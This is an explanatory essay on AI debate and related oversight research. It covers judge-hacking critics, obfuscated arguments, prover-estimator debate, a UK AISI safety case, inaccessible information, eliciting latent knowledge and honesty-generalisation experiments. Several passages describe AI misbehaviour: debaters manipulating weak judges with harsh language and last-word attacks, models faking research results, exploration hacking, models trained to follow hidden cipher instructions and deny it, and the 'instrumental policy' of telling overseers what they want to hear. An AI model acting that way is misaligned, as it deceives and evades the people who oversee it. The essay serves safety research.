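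In early runs with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, they grew longer and longer, Bob won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The reported results come from runs that penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The drawback of limiting length is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

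Another experiment rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones himself, but he learned only slowly to persuade this judge of the correct verdict.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment in which the critic did mislead the judge. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. After about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often started by agreeing that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the last statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

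Even so, the proposer's solutions kept improving, and ended up better than those from consultancy but worse than those from training on the answer key. This is possible because the training method compares each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 5 per cent of correct solutions and 1 per cent of wrong ones. It is a terrible judge, but correct solutions still get more reward on average than wrong ones. If it rejected everything, the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

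Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gains only by getting the solution rejected and has the last word. Kenton and colleagues' basic debate shares both features, so they can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues blame the task instead. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to make room for improvement. A debater with little left to learn about maths may gain more from learning about the judge.

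The length of the critiques seems at least as important. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens (pieces of words) per statement, several times the 150-word cap, and Kenton and colleagues' own critic dominated when it could write at length. A stronger judge also helps. When Wells and colleagues used a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge, the problem developed more slowly and was milder. They report only one random seed, so we shouldn't read much into the exact curves. The obvious next experiment is to repeat their training with short critiques.

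The critic may not need to be trained. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training by generating 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each, then selecting the ones that do best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the best critiques made no detectable difference. If this result holds up, much of the benefit of debate comes from having any critic, and the contest between two improving players adds little.

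Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in early runs, where results were no better with a critic that didn't learn than with no critic. Their evidence counts for more on this point because selection can only choose from what a model already says, while training can produce a trick that works on every problem, like Alice's impersonations. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of selection, and its main results come from 28 questions.

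### What the judges could already check

Debate is meant to work when the debaters know things that the judge would struggle to understand even with time and the right documents. The debaters in these experiments had no such knowledge. In the story experiments, the judge lacked the text but could have understood it. In Carro and colleagues' study, the facts were public, and a participant could have looked them up. Flash Lite could solve about two-thirds of Kenton and colleagues' problems without help.

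Joshua Engels and co-authors (2025), cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised model, but all four games succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

The maths experiments may be harder on the judge in one respect than debate is supposed to be. The judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be right even when a step is wrong. If Bob exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out the correct answer. In the original proposal, the judge could have decided the debate on that step alone.

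Researchers chose tasks with known answers so that they could measure whether debate leads judges to the right ones. The tasks for which debate is most needed, such as assessing a research plan, have no known answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models on these tasks and using the verdicts of a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the correct answers. This would show whether debate leads a weak judge to the same verdict as a stronger one, but a mistake shared by both would count as a success.

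## What if neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument?

OpenAI's early debates between people were a harder test than most later ones, because the judges found the subject confusing. In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their co-workers had people debate physics puzzles, looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, and changed the rules to stop each one. These changes stopped most tactics, but a dishonest debater could still defend a false answer with an argument so long that nobody, including that debater, knew where it went wrong.

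### The physics debates

The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. It stays the same, because the floating cube already displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The debaters, a mix of researchers and contractors, understood the puzzles well.

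Barnes and colleagues first planned to show written debates to online workers and measure whether the workers' accuracy improved. They then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team then stopped looking for small average gains and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. For later debates they accepted only judges who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

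In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often stay vague. In one debate, when the honest debater asked whether uneven density in the ice would change the answer, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Structured rounds made this harder. Each debater makes an argument consisting of a few short claims and then objects to the other's claims. The next round is about one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

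But short claims are often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "Displacement" here could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and air together, which determines the water level and does not increase. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

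The answer was to let debaters cross-examine a saved copy of their opponent. The honest debater can ask the copy which displacement it meant, and the copy must answer without knowing which step will be attacked. If it says the ice alone, the conclusion that water spills over no longer follows. If it says the ice and the air, the claim that displacement increases is false. If several copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

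Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to approximate having one. One method was to return to the earlier round whenever an answer surprised the other side, settle what the debater had meant, and replay the debate from there. Another was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed claim, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes on what they meant.

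Debaters also need to state probabilities, because some claims are uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98 per cent while the liar says 99.99. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead used a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters the best expected score when they state their true probability. One such rule scores each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. Over 100 such claims, the liar gains about 2 points on the honest debater from the 98 true claims and loses about 10.6 on the two false ones.

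### An error that nobody can find

The first sign of the remaining problem came when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, and argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

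Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument with a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate. They also give a recipe for making one. Suppose F is false, and the liar picks a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false. The liar argues that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these two steps is wrong. If A is true, the second step fails, and if A is false, the first one does. (In formal logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.)

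The liar can then support each step with two more in the same way, using a new unknown statement each time. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps at the bottom, only one of which is false. In physics debates, the liar picks sub-claims that sound like an honest debater's and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

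### The factors of RSA-2048

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is much harder. The largest number in the same series to be publicly factored is RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits compared with 2,048. Eric Lu of Cognition factored it in September 2026 using a known method and about 4,900 days of computing on graphics chips, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. In November, Google published a paper by one of its AI systems that claims a better guarantee on how long factoring takes. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google had not yet released the files for checking the proof by computer, and that the paper does not show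 a practical way to break RSA. Rumours followed that an AI had cracked RSA-2048. 路老闆's *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎* (2026) reports that no government, company or research team had announced such a break by 5 December.

Suppose two models debate whether RSA-2048 is prime. The honest one runs the quick test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The liar has to deny that the number has a smaller factor. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the liar splits the range up to the square root in two and claims that neither part contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which. A debater who could always tell would find the factor after about a thousand splits. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 16, Bob could follow her error down to 15 because he knew the true counts, but here he would have to guess at every step.

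The liar can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong, without knowing which. In both cases, one debater calls the argument sound and the other calls it flawed, and almost every step the judge could check is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. An honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than looking for a factor, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They found honest and dishonest physics arguments harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

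A commenter suggested debating whether the liar's argument is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next thing to try, but said an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems and feeling that this approach will get messy, which is hard to defend to a layperson. Barnes also said nobody had systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. Largely the same people built the physics arguments and judged them hard to refute, so we don't know how often an expert who wasn't involved would have found the flaws.

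### Small or robust

If the debaters don't know where to look, the judge can only check steps at random. If one of 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who checks ten has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If 100 are flawed, the chance of finding at least one is about 65 per cent.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument deserves trust only if random checks would probably expose it if it were false. It has to be either small enough to check thoroughly or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. A "small" argument can still be far too long for a person to read, because its size is judged relative to the computation used in training. But they believe that for many important decisions, no argument is small or robust enough.

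Amplification has the same weakness, even though nobody in it is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose H has to decide whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the question into a thousand searches for a factor. No copy of X can search its part of the range, so each reasonably replies that its part almost certainly contains no factor. If H accepts all thousand replies, H will wrongly conclude that the number is prime. Barnes described amplification's equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a way of splitting a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer. H can't always tell this from a good split without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

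This is consistent with the 2018 theory, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 and would always find the flaw. Under that assumption, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination. Real models have limited computing power, but the researchers had hoped that the models' learned shortcuts would guide them through arguments too long to write out. They later decided this was too optimistic.

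Barnes and Christiano claim that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA resembles NP, except that the checker can use random numbers and has a small chance of error. In practice, a debater must be able to write out the whole argument in terms the judge can follow, so that the opponent can check it for unsupported steps. But experts are often right to be 90 per cent sure of something even when they can't produce such an argument in a reasonable time.

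### Writing out the whole argument

Theorists first responded by accepting this limit and trying to make debate work well within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up post, gives the example of reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Someone has to find the studies, throw out those with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest. If there are 400 studies, Alice writes out the whole review, including a prediction of what a person would say about each study's methods. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using at most one human judgement. Bob doesn't have to guess,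 because he can repeat every step himself.

A model may reach an answer in a million steps by using shortcuts that people can't follow. If the version people can judge takes the square of that number of steps, Alice has to write out a trillion. She could instead write only the short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes. But then some steps may be questions that neither debater can answer, and one of those steps may be wrong, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

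The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument depends on. In the factoring debate, he might multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. If she can't, there is little reason to believe her claim to have ruled out factors of RSA-2048. This test works only when Bob can pose a problem whose solution he already knows, and the post includes cases where it fails.

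### Putting a probability on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to expanding one branch at a time, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. Alice is called the prover and Bob the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that is larger the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
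2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into a few subclaims whose answers settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The protocol compares what these probabilities imply about the claim with Bob's earlier figure. If the implied figure differs in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
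6. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim, with higher stakes.
7. When the claims are simple enough, a person rules on the last one, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict in the same way.

Suppose Alice claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten parts that are equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that none of them does. In ordinary debate, Bob would have to name the part that contains it, and would be right one time in ten. Here he can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, which is consistent with his earlier statement that the number isn't prime.

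Alice now has to say whether one of those 90 per cent figures is too high or too low. Suppose a person could check her chosen part directly. If she says the figure is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the part contains no factor and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so over many such numbers she gains nothing on average. She also gains nothing on average by saying it is too high.

An honest Alice can do better against a Bob who lies. Suppose her claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of 10 per cent and she says that is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims are accurate, they imply a much higher figure and she wins. If he keeps lying, he must give some subclaim too low a probability. She can then challenge that subclaim in the same way, and continue until he stops lying or the human judge contradicts him. The stakes rise so that this win outweighs any earlier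 losses.

### When an argument is stable

Honest Alice's strategy fails if Bob can spread his lie across so many subclaims that no single one looks wrong. The protocol therefore assumes stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims don't make a large difference to the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors coincide.

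Their example of a stable argument is a count of drug trials. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of the 200 are wrong. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, this happens at most 4 per cent of the time, so ρ is 4.

A mathematical proof of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, is not stable. If each step had a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two steps were ever wrong together, the conclusion would be wrong every time, so ρ is 1,000. Bob could reject a correct proof by lowering his probability for each step by 0.1 percentage points, and Alice would gain almost nothing from showing that any one of those estimates was too low.

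Stability also determines how many debates it takes to get a useful signal. Suppose each claim splits into ten, three levels deep. If Bob can catch a lie only by guessing the right branch, he does so about once in 1,000 debates. If every claim still holds when fewer than half of its ten supports fail, ρ is 2 and, ignoring constant factors, around eight debates are enough. If every claim needs all ten supports, ρ is 10 and the protocol takes about 1,000 debates, as many as guessing.

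Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for claims that depend on a lot of imperfect evidence. This division would make sense if important questions fell into those two groups, but long causal predictions, such as whether a tunnel will flood, may depend on both empirical evidence and a chain of steps that all have to hold.

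### Rejecting lies and accepting truths

The protocol's guarantee against false claims does not require stability. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from gaining more than a tiny amount, on average, by lying. He can do this without knowing where the flaw is, by giving probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce these probabilities with limited extra computation.

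The bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims Alice makes at once. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof's method for constructing Bob also requires the true answers, so developers can't run it. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is nearly as good. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving Bob several training updates for each one Alice gets.

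The guarantee for true claims has stricter conditions: Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and she must have a stable argument. She can then earn a minimum reward whatever Bob does. One stable argument is enough, since training should teach her to prefer it to unstable ones. But if every argument she can find is unstable, the protocol rejects her true claim, even when both debaters know it is true. Both guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so an individual debate can still go wrong.

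The stability condition has changed since 2025. The original version used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version, from July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim.

### Barnes's doubts

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum, where Barnes replied. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples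 from 2020. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

Irving agreed with this assessment. Jacob Pfau, who worked with Irving on the safety case, was less sure. He suggested that many people had thought obfuscated arguments could make debate accept falsehoods, and that the result should be significant news to them. Both readings seem fair. The protocol gives a liar's opponent a workable strategy, which earlier recursive debates did not, but it doesn't help a debater defend a true claim when the only argument for it is long and fragile.

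Barnes saw some reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be hard to build in practice, and the 2020 recipe might fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. Honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used poor tactics, and perhaps could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, in their protocol at the time, enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. They added that a judge may be unable to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

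Barnes thinks a better protocol would detect whether the debaters would know which part of an argument to attack if it contained a flaw. Debaters with the right mathematical concepts can quickly assess a step in the proof of a primality test, but they can't do this for a claim that some range contains no factor. A judge who could recognise this difference could accept the first argument and reject the second, even though both are long and unstable.

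Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that this protocol, like ordinary debate, needs two debaters of similar ability, and that Bob should also be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she is using. This rules out saving compute by using a small model to check a large one.

Irving also said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the subject, and to test whether those judges reach the right answer very reliably. Barnes would not count a small but statistically significant improvement over a baseline as success.

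### A safety case with open assumptions

In May 2025, UK AISI had already described how a developer might use this kind of debate to argue that a particular system is safe. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company, and the main danger is that the AI sabotages the work, for example by faking results. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained to check such papers must find it true in several debates.

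The argument has four parts. The model has learned in training to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. A model that plays this well gives correct answers most of the time. The error rate stays low while the model is in use because developers keep training it on the same game. Finally, the model can't do unacceptable harm with the few errors that remain.

The last part holds only in a low-stakes setting, where serious harm would require many bad actions. UK AISI tries to create such a setting with the offline data centre and the resets, but does not expect to have one for the most dangerous systems. The sketch also excludes research questions that involve value judgements.

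The first part requires evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it. Its training scores would then level off as if it had found the best strategy. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this but says nobody yet knows how to do so robustly, which it calls a major gap.

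For the second part, the sketch assumes a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and suggests that prover-estimator debate may fill this role. It also requires stability for most of the questions researchers will ask, but has only a placeholder for the evidence. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could change the meaning of a term from one subclaim to another, much as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg's displacement. A person who sees only the final claim might not notice.

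The sketch also assumes good human input. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers as an enormous process in which people judge the end of every possible line of argument. If people make the same mistake at many of those ends, the process gives the wrong answer, and so does a debate that reproduces it perfectly. Since a model will stand in for people in most debates, developers also need to show that it predicts people's judgements faithfully and doesn't collude with the debaters.

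UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Researchers could compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes on questions whose answers nobody can check. The sketch also doesn't specify how low the rate of systematic error has to be. UK AISI concludes that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it.

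## What can a model know that no argument brings out?

Debate and amplification both work by checking reasons. Barnes and Christiano worked on the hypothesis that this covers only one of two broad ways to know something, which is reasoning in steps, as in logic or computation. The other is generalising from data, as a doctor does when recognising a rash at a glance after seeing thousands of others.

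The second kind includes the rule of thumb that Barnes described to Filan, which a debater can't defend in a few steps. In the transit example, the model might predict that the cheap tunnels will flood because they resemble, in some unnamed mixture of soil, slope and pump design, tunnels that flooded in its training data. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people who supervise decisions based on such knowledge may need a reason to trust what a model has learned from data. They expected machine-learning experiments and theory to help more with this than further debates between people.

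### What Alice is thinking

Christiano had described the problem in June 2020, in *Inaccessible Information*. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict her well, the model probably has to represent what she is thinking. But nobody can compare a report of her thoughts with the thoughts themselves, so developers can't reward the model for reporting them accurately.

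Christiano counts information as accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. For example, people can check predictions about tomorrow, and a model that learns to make them by simulating physics might also predict next year correctly, though he wasn't sure even of that. Everything else the model knows is inaccessible. People can check how senators vote but not what alliances lie behind the votes, and they can see what is on a computer screen but not whether someone has compromised the computer. They can also tell whether an argument convinces them, but it may do so without being correct.

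One could train the model to answer checkable questions correctly and all others at least plausibly and consistently. That would rule out nonsense, but the model could still follow either of two policies. It could translate what it believes into English, or it could give whichever answer it predicts will score best, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. A model following the instrumental policy would answer a question about whether Alice is happy with whatever the questioner will find most believable.

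Christiano feared that the instrumental policy would be easier to learn than honesty, because a model that predicts people already has most of what it needs to predict what they will believe, but needs extra machinery to describe its picture of Alice's mind in words. A weak model would be bad at guessing what its trainers want to hear, but he expected that by the time models reached human level, the instrumental policy would score as well as honesty, and better wherever the truth looks slightly wrong to the supervisor. A commenter doubted that the two policies differ much in complexity, because an honest model also has to choose which of many true statements to make, so it must know what the questioner would find relevant.

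### Why the missing knowledge could be dangerous

Not knowing Alice's mood is no catastrophe, but Christiano was worried about competition. He compared the situation to a company that makes every decision by running trials on numbers it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill and its research would stall, because the trials don't measure any of these things.

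People who want AI to help them need true answers to particular questions, such as whether a plan would leave them in a good position next year. The answer depends on which technologies will matter, the political situation and whether somebody is manipulating them, and much of that information may be inaccessible. An AI with a harmful goal doesn't have to report any of it. If training can instil even one ambitious long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, the AI can use everything it knows to pursue that goal, including what people can't get it to report.

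This argument assumes that somebody builds such an AI, on purpose or by accident, and that inaccessible knowledge is valuable enough to decide who wins. Christiano left to other discussions how likely somebody is to build one and how much harm would result.

Christiano didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could be a complete solution. In amplification, if no tree of questions ever produces a piece of knowledge, X never learns to report it, although a model trained directly on the data would have and use it. Christiano still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up. He told a commenter that he hadn't become more pessimistic about it and was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he expected to be hard for other strategies too.

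Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) drew a more radical conclusion from a thought experiment about a world that has machine learning but never had Newton. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations predicts where the planets will be. It has presumably discovered the law of gravity in some form, but nobody can read the law off its millions of weights. Rewarding it for short, plausible explanations trains it to produce explanations that people find plausible, which may not match what it learned. Flint took this as a strong case against building AI by search, where developers set up a test and look for whatever passes it. Flint thought developers should more often design AI from an understanding of how its parts work, as people design microwaves and aeroplanes.

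Christiano agreed that design works well elsewhere, but replied that in AI it was losing badly to search. He saw his job as preparing for the case where search stays ahead, and his main hope for design was that AI systems might one day do it. Other commenters on Flint's reply pointed out that ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without Newton's laws, so the network may not contain those laws. They added that even a system whose learning algorithm people wrote by hand and fully understand will gain knowledge that nobody put there when it reads a book.

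### From honesty to priors

If an honest model and an instrumental one give the same answers to every question people can check, something other than the answers has to decide which of them training produces. Bayes' rule shows what that is. Let D be the checkable questions with their answers. The odds of the two hypotheses after seeing D are

P(honest | D) / P(instrumental | D) = [P(D | honest) / P(D | instrumental)] × [P(honest) / P(instrumental)]

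The first fraction on the right compares how well the two models explain the data. If they explain it equally well, the fraction equals 1, and the odds after training are the same as the odds before. So if the prior favours the instrumental model by four to one, the odds will still be four to one after a million examples. A neural network's architecture and training procedure act much like a prior because they make some patterns easier to learn than others, although the network doesn't literally assign probabilities to hypotheses before it sees data. In the husky example, this determined whether the network learned to identify a husky as a wolf-like dog or by the white pixels.

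Predictable mistakes by the supervisor make things worse. Suppose the honest model assigns each wrong label a probability of 10 per cent, the instrumental model assigns it 90 per cent, and they agree on all the correct labels. Each wrong label then multiplies the odds in favour of the instrumental model by nine, so three wrong labels would outweigh prior odds of 700 to one in favour of the honest model.

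In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems that match both cases. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to tell correct code from incorrect code. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, which will be wrong when the bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that training on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee honesty if the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. If the evaluator's mistakes also occur during training and follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible on the feedback imitates the evaluator.

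The first theorem applies to training methods that don't favor any of the models that do equally well in training. Real methods do favor some, so the result leaves open the possibility that they favor honest ones. It shows that anyone who relies on feedback alone is also relying on the training method to favor honest models. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the tunnel example, where the model uses a concept that humans have no name for.

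Christiano argued in 2020 that neural networks have the wrong built-in preferences, or priors, and that this is a safety problem. Part of his case concerns an idealised learner whose hypotheses are computer programs, with shorter programs counted as more plausible. Suppose the programming language is so clumsy that every character has to appear ten times. A theory of the world that should take 1,000 characters then takes 10,000. A program could instead use 2,000 characters for an interpreter for a better language and state the theory in that language, for 3,000 in total. The learner would strongly favour the program with the interpreter because it is shorter. With enough data, any two priors of this general kind lead to the same conclusions, but we don't have enough data on the important questions.

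Christiano thought reasoning could provide a similar detour. An agent that thinks about which worlds are likely has a better prior than "short programs are likely", so the simplest good predictor may contain such an agent. The agent may care about making good predictions in a sense that doesn't extend to questions nobody can check. Or it may want something else and predict well only while people are checking. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice. The step from idealised programs to real networks is the weakest in the argument, because training adjusts a network gradually rather than comparing all possible programs by length.

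Christiano argued that this handicap may be worse for safe developers than for unsafe ones, even though both use the same networks, because of the asymmetry between harmful and helpful plans. An AI with a simple goal may never need to answer the questions on which the network's preferences mislead it, while people who want to know whether their lives are going well ask such questions all the time. He therefore wanted to replace the network's preferences with people's own sense of what is plausible, which is the aim of learning the prior.

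### The hope that honesty generalises

All this effort would be unnecessary if models trained to answer easy questions honestly also answered hard ones honestly. Christiano (2021) set out this hope fairly in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, although he had avoided relying on it. Developers train a model to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions whose answers people know. If the model buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should say so when asked. The hope is that the model will learn the rule "say what you believe" because it is simple and fits all the answers. Christiano's impression from seven years of conversations was that a large share of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this to work, while many alignment researchers are very sceptical.

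*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes a test. A language model that has read plenty of English and French, but few translations, learns to answer questions in English about French sentences. People train it to give accurate answers about grammar and definitions, but only plausible answers about tone. Bilingual speakers then check whether its answers about tone are true. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so a wrong answer would suggest that it isn't reporting what it knows.

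Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50 per cent. He chose only a few categories because the real situation also has few: questions people can answer quickly, questions they can answer with care, and questions they never get right. He also saw a weakness in the test, because the model's training text contains many honest discussions of French but no explanations of things that no human knows. A model that plays StarCraft but has never read about it would be a fairer subject.

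### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and co-workers at OpenAI tried a related experiment on a larger scale, under the name weak-to-strong generalisation. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct answers and use it to label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model on those labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how good it could have been. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

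PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it, so any recovery is some evidence for the hope. Burns and co-workers raised the fraction recovered by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions. A later theoretical study, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), explains how a student can outperform its supervisor when the strong model has already learned the relevant feature before training on weak labels. The labels then only need to indicate which feature to use, though some error remains in the analysis.

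These results don't contradict the theorem about learnable mistakes, because it concerns models that fit their feedback as well as possible. A student that outperforms its supervisor disagrees with some of the labels it was trained on, so it hasn't fully fit its feedback. Longer training or a more capable student might remove that advantage. Human mistakes are also probably easier to imitate than a small model's, because a language model is trained on billions of words that contain them.

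### What the newer experiments found

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested honesty in five settings where models say things they appear to know are false. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had learned to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. The researchers used no training data that required understanding these settings. They trained the models on unrelated examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, and the average rate of honest answers rose from 27 to 52 per cent. Also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65 per cent.

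That is real generalisation. It can't come from learning new facts, because the training included no supervision on the test questions. But about a third of the answers were still dishonest. Most of these models lied because researchers had trained or prompted them to, and a model that had learned to tell people what they want to hear without anyone intending it might respond differently.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) shows more directly what such training teaches. It reports on models trained to admit, when asked, that an earlier answer was false. The researchers picked very hard questions that the model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its belief differed from the truth. When they trained it to make admissions that matched the truth, the honesty mostly failed to carry over to other situations. When the admissions matched the model's mistaken belief,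 much of the honesty did carry over. Models can apparently learn to report what they believe, which is what the optimists need. But people who write training labels know only what they themselves think is true. Where a model knows better than they do, their labels contradict its belief, as the labels did in the version where honesty mostly failed to carry over.

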